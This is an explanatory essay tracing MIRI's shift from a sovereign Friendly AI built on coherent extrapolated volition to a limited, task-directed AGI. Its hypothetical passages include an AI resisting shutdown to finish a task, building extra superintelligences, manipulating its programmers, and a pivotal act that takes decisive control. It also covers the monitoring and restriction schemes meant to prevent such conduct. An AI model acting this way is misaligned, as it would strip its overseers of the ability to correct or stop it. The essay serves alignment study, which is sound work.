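# How MIRI's goal changed from a sovereign Friendly AI to a task-directed AGI

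## MIRI and the assumptions behind both goals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend, especially once it is smarter than they are. From about 2004, they wanted the first smarter-than-human AI to act on its own for the good of all humanity, indefinitely. Between about 2014 and 2017, they came to favor a much more limited one that would do one job on human orders and leave the long-run future for later.

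Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the institute at the age of twenty and has supplied most of its strategic ideas. Two executive directors also shaped its strategy. According to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Luke Muehlhauser, who held the post from 2011 to 2015, moved the institute from outreach toward mathematical research, and Nate Soares succeeded him and served until 2023. The staff's daily work shifted from building a community around the risks of AI (roughly 2006 to 2012) to theoretical research in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy program in 2017. These changes in method were separate from the change of goal, which makes sense only in light of two beliefs that Yudkowsky formed early and that underlie both goals.

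### Building it fast

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI on July 27, 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) writes that it originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because it assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral, which is nearly the opposite of its later worry.

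Yudkowsky had worked out an argument for this in 1997, and he retold it, without much mercy toward his younger self, in a series of blog posts in 2008. The version in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* goes roughly like this. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. In symbols, the expected value of an action a is then

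EV(a) = p · V(a) + (1 − p) · 0

where V(a) is the value of the action if life does have meaning. The second term is the same whatever anyone does, so it drops out, and we may as well act as though life has meaning. Humans have argued for millennia about what that meaning is, so we need a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level) to find out for us. And if someone objects that the superintelligence might kill everybody? Then either killing everybody is the right thing to do, or nothing is right or wrong and the objection has no footing.

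Yudkowsky later saw that the zero was unnecessary, because a world in which every outcome is worth exactly 100 would cancel just as well. The real problem is that he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that understood a moral truth would be motivated by it, so a machine clever enough to discover what is right would do it. The formula has no term for the most important case, in which some outcomes are better by human standards and the machine does not care.

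Yudkowsky also wanted to hurry because he feared nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. He expected it to produce weapons, and he thought humanity might not survive if they came before superintelligence.

### Why Yudkowsky reversed himself

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when, according to his account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was presumably one of them. So Yudkowsky began to sketch a fallback morality for the AI, in case pure reasoning gave it no motives of its own. He thought he was fixing a minor problem, but this was the first time he had tried to work out in technical terms how a programmer could put values into a machine.

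This probably explains why the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which seems at odds with expecting AI to be friendly without deliberate effort. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose behavior reliably benefits humans, and for the study of how to build one. He had taken up that problem in the year the institute was founded. In June 2001 he published a near-book-length design study, *Creating Friendly AI*. By then he accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money, as he admits in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. That July the institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help.

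*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the break to late 2002. It was caused by the idea of an optimization process, which Yudkowsky describes in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. An optimization process is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He already had two examples, human intelligence and natural selection. He stumbled on a third while trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thinking. Comparing the three, he saw that what they had in common did not include morality.

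Applied to an AI, the idea comes down to a standard formula from decision theory. The system picks the action a that maximizes

Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

where P(o | a) is its estimate of how likely outcome o is if it takes action a, and U(o), the utility function, is a number for how strongly it favors that outcome. Intelligence, on this picture, consists of accurate estimates and an efficient search through the available actions. The values sit entirely in U. A programmer can write in a different U and leave the rest alone, and a system that gets better at prediction simply gets more of whatever U scores highly. When Yudkowsky looked at his own 1997 design in this light, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity to no purpose. It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools: computers with no programs to run, stored energy with no use.

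The general claim was later named the *orthogonality thesis*. It states that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. Accepting it doesn't require believing that AIs will be malevolent or that they can't have good values, only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. The conclusion that a badly designed superintelligence would be lethal also depends on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seize the same resources. The stock example is a machine that wants only paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Yudkowsky put both claims to the economist Bryan Caplan, and Caplan (2016) published them with his replies. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to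 judge.

The jargon included a denial of *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who truly sees that something is right is thereby moved to do it. A philosopher who wants to resist the orthogonality thesis will probably dispute this denial, arguing that a machine with no motivation to do good has not fully understood what good is. The philosopher may be right, but even without that understanding the machine could predict and plan far better than any human, and those abilities are what make it dangerous.

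Another objection came from a reader posting as Roko, in the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He argued that many minds, including his own, are not optimizers of this kind, and that a formula's simplicity is no reason to build a superintelligence on it. Yudkowsky granted that humans do not maximize expected utility, but he kept the insight. His concession does little to weaken the narrow point that good values are not automatic, which holds if intelligence and values are separate in even some of the minds that engineers might build. A better question is whether engineers *should* build that sort of mind, and the orthogonality thesis does not settle it.

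Nearly all of this account rests on Yudkowsky's memory of events six or more years old. He said he was unsure of the order of events and even of the year, and one commenter thought the change had happened about a year earlier. MIRI dates its turn to the alignment problem to around 2003, and evidence from the time fits that date reasonably well. The institute canceled Flare in 2003. In a mailing list update that April, Yudkowsky was still looking for bright programmers, but he was also planning a book on rationality to attract them. He had learned to say "I'm not ready", which he describes as terribly difficult to say among people who respect only code.

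### Fast local takeoff

If an AI does not have good values by default, someone has to put them in, and Yudkowsky thought they would get only one attempt.

The underlying idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper Yudkowsky takes as the starting point of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that surpassed humans at it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Whether this process speeds up or stops depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. *Fast local takeoff* is the assumption that it speeds up within a single project, so that one AI could quickly become far more capable than everything else in the world.

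Both adjectives matter. A fast takeoff turns a small lead into a total one. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If going from human level to superintelligence takes two weeks, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes ten years, the rival is close behind the whole way, and so are many other projects. But speed is not enough on its own, because if projects buy, copy or steal each other's improvements, all of them can advance together even when progress is rapid.

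In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) committed himself to a fast takeoff, in which AI reaches superintelligence in "weeks or hours" rather than the months or years that a cautious forecaster would assume. His first reason was prudence. The builder of a toll bridge should expect few cars when estimating revenue but many heavy trucks when choosing the steel. Similarly, a designer of Friendly AI should prepare for the fastest and most powerful AI, since a design that is safe in that case should also be safe in milder ones. His second reason was the stakes. On a strict calculation, he thought, a 0.1 percent chance of the superintelligence scenario should weigh as much in our planning as the certainty of an AI that merely runs a city's traffic. He also called the ultrarapid takeoff the most likely outcome. Neither reason is evidence for that claim, which needs a separate argument about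 how self-improvement behaves.

The economist Robin Hanson did not accept that argument, and he and Yudkowsky debated it at length online in late 2008 under the nickname "foom". Hanson expected growth to come from many groups that trade with and learn from one another, so that no single group gets far ahead. They disagreed more about economics and the nature of intelligence than about ethics, and they did not resolve the dispute. A reader might reasonably discount Yudkowsky's confidence, given what he had been sure of in 1997. The essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, makes roughly this case, with evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. That record is a reason to want his argument spelled out, though it does not show that the argument is wrong.

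If Yudkowsky is right, the first AI to improve itself past the human level would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. Nobody could count on being able to shut down a faulty first version, or on other AIs, markets or governments to hold it in check. That one system would determine the future, so the central question of AI strategy becomes what its builders should make it do.

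Many people find the question alarming because it puts a handful of programmers in a position to decide for everyone. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky rejected the charge that such a plan amounts to declaring total war on the rest of humanity. He imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules and then fading into the background, but added that he was not entitled to program even that preference into the machine.

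Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, also raised a practical objection in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and act across most domains that humans can handle. A team that insisted on solving Friendliness first would therefore be beaten to AGI, and would probably miss important things without a concrete AGI design to study. Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. Both had a point, but the two points are hard to reconcile under fast local takeoff, because a team would then gain nothing by finishing second or by finishing first with an AGI that wasn't Friendly.

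In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript hosted by Open Philanthropy, which later funded MIRI, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to a random AGI project on the brink of destroying the world. He said the project would need to have worked with great care from the start, though it did not have to be at MIRI.

### Oracle, genie, sovereign, tool

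The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the possible answers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted advanced AIs into types he called "castes", which the online reading guide *Superintelligence 15* lists as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools.

An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and pursues long-term goals in the world without asking for instructions at each step, like a trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance for twenty years under the single instruction to look after the child. A tool, such as a pocket calculator, is not an agent. It has no goals and does what its user makes it do.

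Bostrom did not think that oracles, genies and sovereigns differed much in the power they would ultimately make available, even though the first two sound much safer. Someone with a superintelligent oracle could ask it how to build a sovereign. The three castes differ in the safety precautions that go with them and in how often a human has a chance to stop the AI.

Yudkowsky had imagined an extreme sovereign long before the term was used in this sense. In the "Sysop Scenario" of *Creating Friendly AI*, a Friendly superintelligence runs as the operating system for all matter in human space and makes it physically impossible to kill or harm people without their permission. He offered the scenario as one conceivable result, to show how much would depend on getting Friendliness right.

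### The two goals

MIRI's first goal was to build a sovereign, an AI that acts without waiting for orders. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that this AI should work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on those wishes so far as they agree.

The second goal was a *task-directed AGI*, which follows human orders of limited scope, similar to Bostrom's genie. Its operators would use it for a *pivotal act*, typically one that stops anyone else from deploying a lethal AI. Humanity could then take its time over everything else.

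Both goals rest on orthogonality and fast local takeoff, so neither belief can by itself explain why MIRI moved from one goal to the other. Three explanations are worth testing. The first is that a limited task requires its builders to specify much less of human value. The second is that a limited system is easier to engineer, because people can more easily correct and contain it. The third is strategic pressure. AGI seemed nearer and the number of rivals was growing, so a project might have time to build a modest machine but not an ambitious one. If strategic pressure was the main reason, MIRI still thought a sovereign was the better thing to build but no longer expected anyone to get the chance to build one safely in time.

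## The first goal: an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky set out the first goal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in a May 2004 essay of the same name. The essay covers only part of what a Friendly AI would need. Builders would also have to keep the AI's goal fixed while it rewrote its own code, which Yudkowsky then thought fairly straightforward in theory. And they would need a way to specify goals that did not wipe out humanity by default, which he called the hard part. For instance, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

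The essay is about choosing something nice for the AI to do once builders have solved those problems. Yudkowsky worried that people would spend all their time on this choice because it is so much fun to argue about. He required anyone who wanted to speculate about the outcome on his mailing list to donate to the institute first, at a rate of $10 for 48 hours.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks you for that box, but you know the diamond is in box B. If you give him box A, you won't help him, even though he asked for it.

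Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, meaning what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was. To work out Fred's volition, an AI would need a model of Fred's mind, the fact he doesn't know, and a procedure for combining them, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. The dynamic here is trivial. The AI replaces the belief "the diamond is in A" with "the diamond is in B" in its model of Fred, keeps everything else the same, and sees which box the model picks.

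Most questions are much harder. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know what code he would put into a Friendly AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he might become any of several different people along the way. Still, some of his present wishes apply. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

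Yudkowsky offered some rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction, which he expected to replace later. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow and nobody can narrow it down. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. Fred's preference for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as he saw inside. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before the answer looked obvious, and at a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

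### Extrapolating everyone

The AI would begin with every human now alive and predict what each would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. Thinking faster covers cases where an extra week of thought would reveal a simpler plan. Growing up together is included because people affect one another, and a prediction of what someone would become alone in a padded cell would miss the social forces that help make people kind.

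The remaining change, toward the people we wish we were, is the easiest to dispute. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred, but also that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

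In the example of the boxes, the AI only corrects a factual mistake, but here it sides with one part of Fred against another. Yudkowsky can reply that Fred chose the side, since Fred himself wishes to be rid of hatred. This reply works reasonably well if Fred has a settled idea of who he wants to be. If he doesn't, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the extrapolation may multiply Fred's uncertainty. He also thought that humans should not attempt this on each other's behalf beyond the point where a friend would readily agree, because we are bad at it and too fond of meddling.

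Yudkowsky pictured the AI building a model of each mind, as detailed as the prediction required. But a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, and forbidding such models might bias the results. He had no solution and told readers to ask him again in a year.

### Where wishes agree and where they conflict

The AI then has to combine the extrapolated volitions of billions of people. It looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many volitions with little spread or muddle, and without strong opposition from many others. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

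The rules also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and the difference grows as the extrapolation moves further from our present selves. In Yudkowsky's example, our unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

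Where people's wishes conflict and no agreement emerges, the AI does not intervene. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on a wiki about AI alignment, gives two contrasting examples. The AI should stop a paperclip-making machine from eating people, because nearly everybody would want that, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people disagree about them. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

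Yudkowsky thought humanity would agree on some important things, since many quarrels rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also suggested that hatreds cancel out and loves add up. For example, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, but Gandhi loved everyone, so his wishes combine easily with other people's. This idea is attractive but has little evidence behind it, and hatreds do not always cancel, because two large groups can both hate the same small one.

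Yudkowsky called it a real possibility that only 20 percent of people would turn out to care about others, and that the rest would vote for a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He declined to prohibit this outcome in advance, because any restriction the programmers added might exclude something wiser than they were.

Counting the strength of preferences creates a further danger, which Thomas Cederborg identified much later. Arbital had pointed to a model of Bostrom's in which people bargain over the outcome, and each has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Give a good future the value 1, an empty one 0 and the hell −100. If the other 99 percent all want the good future, the value to them of letting the bargaining fail is

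0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A future that includes hell is worse than an empty one, so the majority would do better to hand over everything in exchange for a promise of no hell. The 1 percent could then take the entire future just by having terrible preferences. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him.

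### A first draft that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky expected this procedure to be temporary. He called the programmers' version the *initial dynamic*, and its main job was to work out what humanity would want in its place. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, or nothing at all. The programmers could make mistakes in the first version, as long as it worked well enough to find and correct them.

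This is why he rejected the simpler idea of an AI that gives each person their own extrapolated wish. Humanity as a whole could choose that arrangement later. But if the programmers began with it, separate individuals would have no way to change the rules for how they affect one another, and any error in those rules would be permanent.

The same reasoning led Yudkowsky to declare the essay obsolete two days after writing it, in a passage he left in the final version. He had confused the initial dynamic with what he called a Nice Place to Live, a set of arrangements that people might enjoy living under. A high bar for positive action suits such a place, but in an initial dynamic it could leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first draft, because replacing it would take nearly unanimous agreement. So he moved the rules about coherence out of the required core. He now thought a strong enough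 win should be able to rewrite the dynamic completely, without a compromise.

The main account of this goal was labeled "obsolete", which has probably made Yudkowsky's retreat from it sound bigger than it was. A commenter under *What I Think, If Not Why* was exasperated by the label. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might abandon the whole idea the following year, but he also thought the text was close to right, and he was still referring readers to it in 2008.

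The procedure might run as designed and still produce a horrible result. To guard against this, the programmers could look at the predicted outcome before letting the AI act on it. But Yudkowsky was sure that even an excellent future would contain something to shock us, just as much of life in 2000, including things we consider progress, would have horrified people in 1800. Programmers who saw the outcome would be tempted to fix whatever shocked them. He therefore considered a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance who would look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. This would let the judge prevent a disaster without being able to steer the outcome. Yudkowsky was not sure that a judge would be necessary, and he left that question to a theory of verification that did not yet exist.

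If the answer was no, the programmers could try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but he thought even one failure should make them rethink their whole strategy first. He allowed perhaps three tries and said anyone who needed more was incompetent. If the answer was yes, they would eventually start the AI and give up any special role, including the power to turn it off.

The later proposal on Arbital for dealing with a selfish majority is more elaborate. The AI extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and gives these extrapolated contributors an up-or-down vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors then vote again, and if they reject the new result, the AI shuts down. This may be an improvement,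 but in 2004 Yudkowsky had warned against tampering with the procedure to get the desired result, partly because added complexity creates more chances for error.

### Why a procedure and not a list of values

The target is *indirect*. The programmers specify how to find out what humanity wants, and they leave the answer open. Yudkowsky's reason was partly that any list of values would be incomplete. Suppose, as a simplification, that human motivation were a sum of 245 drives:

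U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

An AI with ten commandments would have, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms. It would then pursue those ten with superhuman skill and sacrifice the other 235 wherever they got in the way. It might keep us safe by taking away our liberty, for example, if liberty was not on the list. (How much of this burden a smaller goal would lift is the subject of a later section.)

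A list of values also preserves its authors' mistakes. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) observes that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Letting values change at random would be no better. The idealized questions in CEV are meant to pick out the changes that are improvements, such as those that come from learning facts or hearing more arguments.

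The third attraction was fairness. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build the first superintelligence and were afraid of getting it wrong. We would want them to extrapolate the volition of all humanity instead of programming in their own values. They would give the same advice to an atheistic American Jew who was about to build one, so each side has a reason to follow it.

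Hanson replied to *What I Think, If Not Why* that even a very abstract value is the value of the person who chose it, and that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie equally is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs all of it. That distinction seems right, but it doesn't make the procedure neutral, and Yudkowsky had conceded in 2004 that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision.

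The choice of whom to count shows the difficulty. On Arbital, the case for counting everyone now alive is that the line is simple to draw and that living people can object if they are left out. If living people would care about animals or the dead on reflection, their extrapolated volitions can protect those groups too. But a commenter on the page listed several other lines that people might defend, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived. The commenter also doubted that equal weighting was a natural way to avoid conflict, since it would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. I think this is a good objection, at least against the claim that everybody would settle on equal weighting.

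### What had to work the first time

Yudkowsky tolerated errors in the initial dynamic but not in the engineering around it. A flawed dynamic can correct itself only if the AI actually runs it and keeps running it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he warned that a single misstep could be fatal.

Someone would first have to turn the essay's language into mathematics. Phrases like "knew more" involve many judgments about what counts as the same person knowing more. According to Arbital, programmers might have to build an AI that learns goals, use it to teach a second layer to do what they know they mean, and run CEV on top of that. They would also need a fair rule for combining people's volitions, without a flaw like the one Cederborg found.

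Then the goal would have to survive self-improvement. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion self-modifications in a row. Some arithmetic makes it clear why he did not think testing was enough. If each modification has an independent probability ε of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives n of them is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

If each of a billion modifications has a one-in-a-billion risk of changing the goal, the goal has about a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. Raising that chance to 99 percent requires a risk of about one in a hundred billion per modification. No realistic amount of testing could establish a risk that small, so builders would need something closer to a proof.

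Yudkowsky and colleagues thought such a guarantee might be possible if it covered what the AI was trying to do rather than what actually happened. Inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could show that it searched for winning positions, but not that it would beat Garry Kasparov. They also expected a competent AI to refuse changes it knew would give it different goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people. The danger comes earlier, while the AI can improve itself but cannot yet predict the results, because its values may drift and then become fixed once it is smart enough to preserve them.

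The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that a proof was possible. ("SIAI" was the institute's abbreviation.) He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This objection is weak as it stands, because the builders need to prove only one particular statement and can choose a design that makes it provable. A more serious problem comes from Gödel's related theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI may be unable to prove that a successor using the same mathematics will reason reliably.

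Hibbard also asked what values would guide the AI while it was still developing, before it could compute anyone's volition. He thought intelligence would depend on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, so the AI would need a source of rewards. He suggested training it on human happiness. He thought the smiley-face example was unfair because a superintelligence could surely tell people from drawings. But a machine that can distinguish them can still pursue the drawings if its training rewarded them.

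### Rival AIs and the case against a treaty

If takeoff were fast and local, a successful sovereign would also have protected humanity from everyone else's AI projects for as long as humanity's volition supported it. Stopping a lethal AI is among the easiest actions to justify under the essay's rules, because hardly anyone wants to die and prevention needs less agreement than positive change. So the plan included no separate act of protection, and the builders only had to finish the sovereign first.

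Yudkowsky did not necessarily want the AI to do much more than provide "emergency first aid" and a breathing space in which humanity could grow up. He guessed that humanity would want this, with people doing most of the work of deciding their own future. A few emergency measures would need much less detailed predictions than a plan for everything. In this respect the first goal was closer to a task-directed AGI than the word "sovereign" suggests, but the AI would still decide, from its extrapolation, which emergencies to treat and how.

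Yudkowsky had written that the programmers could halt the project at any point before the final step and leave humanity no worse off. But as Hibbard pointed out, an AI that shuts down because it can't find a coherent volition does nothing to stop another group from building a superintelligence by other means. Humanity would still be in danger, perhaps with less time left. This is a serious problem because the plan could protect humanity from rivals only by succeeding, yet its main safety measure was to stop whenever something looked wrong.

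Hibbard thought failure was likely, because the AI would be predicting a whole range of possible futures and a single volition might not fit them all. This objection is weaker if the AI needs agreement only on a few emergencies. He also doubted that the institute could build AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over. As a precedent, he cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he continued or publicized the work.

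Yudkowsky and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative of relying mainly on politics to stop everyone from building dangerous AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for restrictions on such technologies in 2000. The group argued that well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits, including the end of many diseases, and would give its owners a competitive advantage. Every country and company would then have a reason to cheat, making a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. Hibbard, who disagreed with the institute about much else, had also expected that a campaign to prevent AI would fail once voters saw what it could do for them.

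The same 2010 paper lists methods for international cooperation on AI development and for avoiding an arms race as research worth starting. But its case against a treaty is one sentence long and does not compare the difficulty of enforcing one with the difficulty of building an AI whose goals would survive a million changes to its code.

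## The second goal: a limited AGI, one decisive act, then time to think

Under CEV, a single AI had to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI and also work out what humanity would want the world to become. Under MIRI's second goal, the AI only has to prevent the destruction, and humans work out for themselves what they want the world to become.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines such a system as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. In a comment on the definition, Yudkowsky explained that this kind of AI carries out short-term goals that its programmers choose, and does not try to forecast the world a million years ahead. This turns out well only if the programmers have correctly worked out how those goals lead to the long-term outcomes they want.

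### One order from start to finish

Suppose the operators want a particular car painted pink, a common example on Arbital. They tell the AI which car to paint, what color and by when. The AI may notice that the order doesn't make clear whether to paint the windows, and ask. This helps only if the AI recognizes the ambiguity and asks about it without steering the operators toward the answer that suits it.

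The AI then describes its plan and the consequences it expects, including any large side effects. The operators can reject the plan if, for example, it involves buying every can of pink paint in California. If they approve it, the AI carries it out, avoiding unnecessary side effects and asking further questions if it needs to, and then stops. The operators look at the car and decide whether to give another order. Yudkowsky called an AI that works this way an "online genie" because it can consult its users before and during the job.

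Stopping is harder to specify than it sounds. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. An order to make as many paperclips as possible obviously has no end point, but filling a cauldron seems to have one. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The expected utility of an action a is then

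EU(a) = P(full | a) · 1 + P(not full | a) · 0 = P(full | a)

and the broomstick can nearly always make this number a little bigger. If it is 99 percent sure that the cauldron is full, another hundred buckets might make it 99.99 percent sure. That is a gain of 0.0099, and the wet floor costs nothing because the floor does not appear in the utility function.

This is why the definition of a task limits effort as well as space and time. Past some point, the AI must judge that more work won't improve the result. Mickey could tell the broomstick to accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, but a plan that floods the workshop would also pass. Yudkowsky therefore wanted *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to satisfy it, and *low impact*, which means completing a task while changing as little else as possible. Both were open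 research problems.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the operators would become a bottleneck. If every medium-term decision needs a human, and deciding well means consulting other AIs that also need humans, the human effort could grow exponentially. He proposed a "pseudo-genie" that consults people only occasionally and otherwise predicts what they would say. He argued that it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the original genie would have failed too. He expected most bad predictions to be harmless, since it takes very little insight to predict that an operator won't order his own death.

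Yudkowsky answered that an AI optimizing for predicted approval might find the rare proposal that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them, even though its prediction of their approval was perfectly accurate. He also wanted humans involved because a mind can be extremely competent and consistent and still have a bad disposition, such as a readiness to give everything away to a blackmailer. He and Christiano did not settle the matter. Christiano's point about the bottleneck seems strong if genies will run an economy, but weaker if the plan needs only a few orders.

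### Oracles, known algorithms and behaviorist genies

Arbital's three subtypes of task-directed AGI include Bostrom's oracle, which might answer only a restricted set of questions, and the *known-algorithm AI*. The latter rewrites its own code very little or not at all, so its builders mostly know which algorithms it is running and how it represents the world. It would not have to keep its goal intact through the billion self-modifications that worried Yudkowsky in the case of a sovereign.

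The *behaviorist genie*, the strangest of them, understands materials and machines extremely well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, but is allowed to model minds only crudely. It is named by analogy with the behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who worked when scientists lost prestige for talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* gives several reasons for the restriction. An AI with only a rough model of its programmers will have difficulty manipulating them. It also won't build models of people so detailed that the models are themselves people, a problem that Yudkowsky had left unsolved in 2004. It won't spend time imagining distant alien superintelligences, and it may have somewhat more difficulty improving itself.

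To enforce this, the builders could give a known-algorithm AI a list of permitted subjects and have human monitors approve each addition. The monitors would never approve the psychology of programmers. This would take great vigilance, especially if the AI generated requests to model humans in a new area every second and someone had to check each one by hand. The builders would also need a reliable way to detect when the AI was modeling a human indirectly, through something that humans had affected.

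The restriction is a serious handicap, because many of the obvious ways to teach an AI what its operators want require it to understand them. Christiano thought the idea could wait until researchers ran out of urgent things to think about. He doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety unless the world was already very well coordinated. And if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, he would see that as a sign of a deep problem that would eventually cause trouble anyway. This is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone, but a weaker reason not to use it as an extra precaution.

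### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky's standard example of a task is to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate without destroying the world. He explained it to the writer Sam Harris in a podcast that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Giving this order doesn't require anyone to settle deep moral questions, such as what makes a human life go well.

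Copying a strawberry cell by cell demands a great deal of skill, because nobody can do it with existing technology and the AI has to invent its own biotechnology. Yudkowsky chose a task that is clearly physically possible but too far beyond us for a weak AI to do. An AI that can do it could also do many other things that its operators never asked for.

Some of these would even help with the strawberries. The AI might build more superintelligences as assistants, or prevent anyone from switching it off before it had finished. Like Mickey's broomstick, it might also keep trying to push the probability of success closer to 1, for example by putting giant fortresses around the plate.

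Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* describes what the builders would have demonstrated if the order went well. Copying the strawberry would show that they can build a capable AI, and getting it to do that instead of something else would show that they can direct it. If the AI then does nothing more, it is probably *corrigible*, meaning that its operators can correct it or shut it down without resistance or manipulation. If it isn't corrigible, it must have an extremely good grasp of what humans mean by doing nothing.

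Yudkowsky told Harris that getting an AI to follow this one order already involves 90 percent of the work of alignment, if not 99 percent. Most of that work is getting a very advanced AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. His example was natural selection, which shaped humans entirely by how well they spread their genes, yet gave them hundreds of smaller goals rather than the explicit goal of spreading their genes. He expected the methods AI researchers were using to produce the same kind of mismatch.

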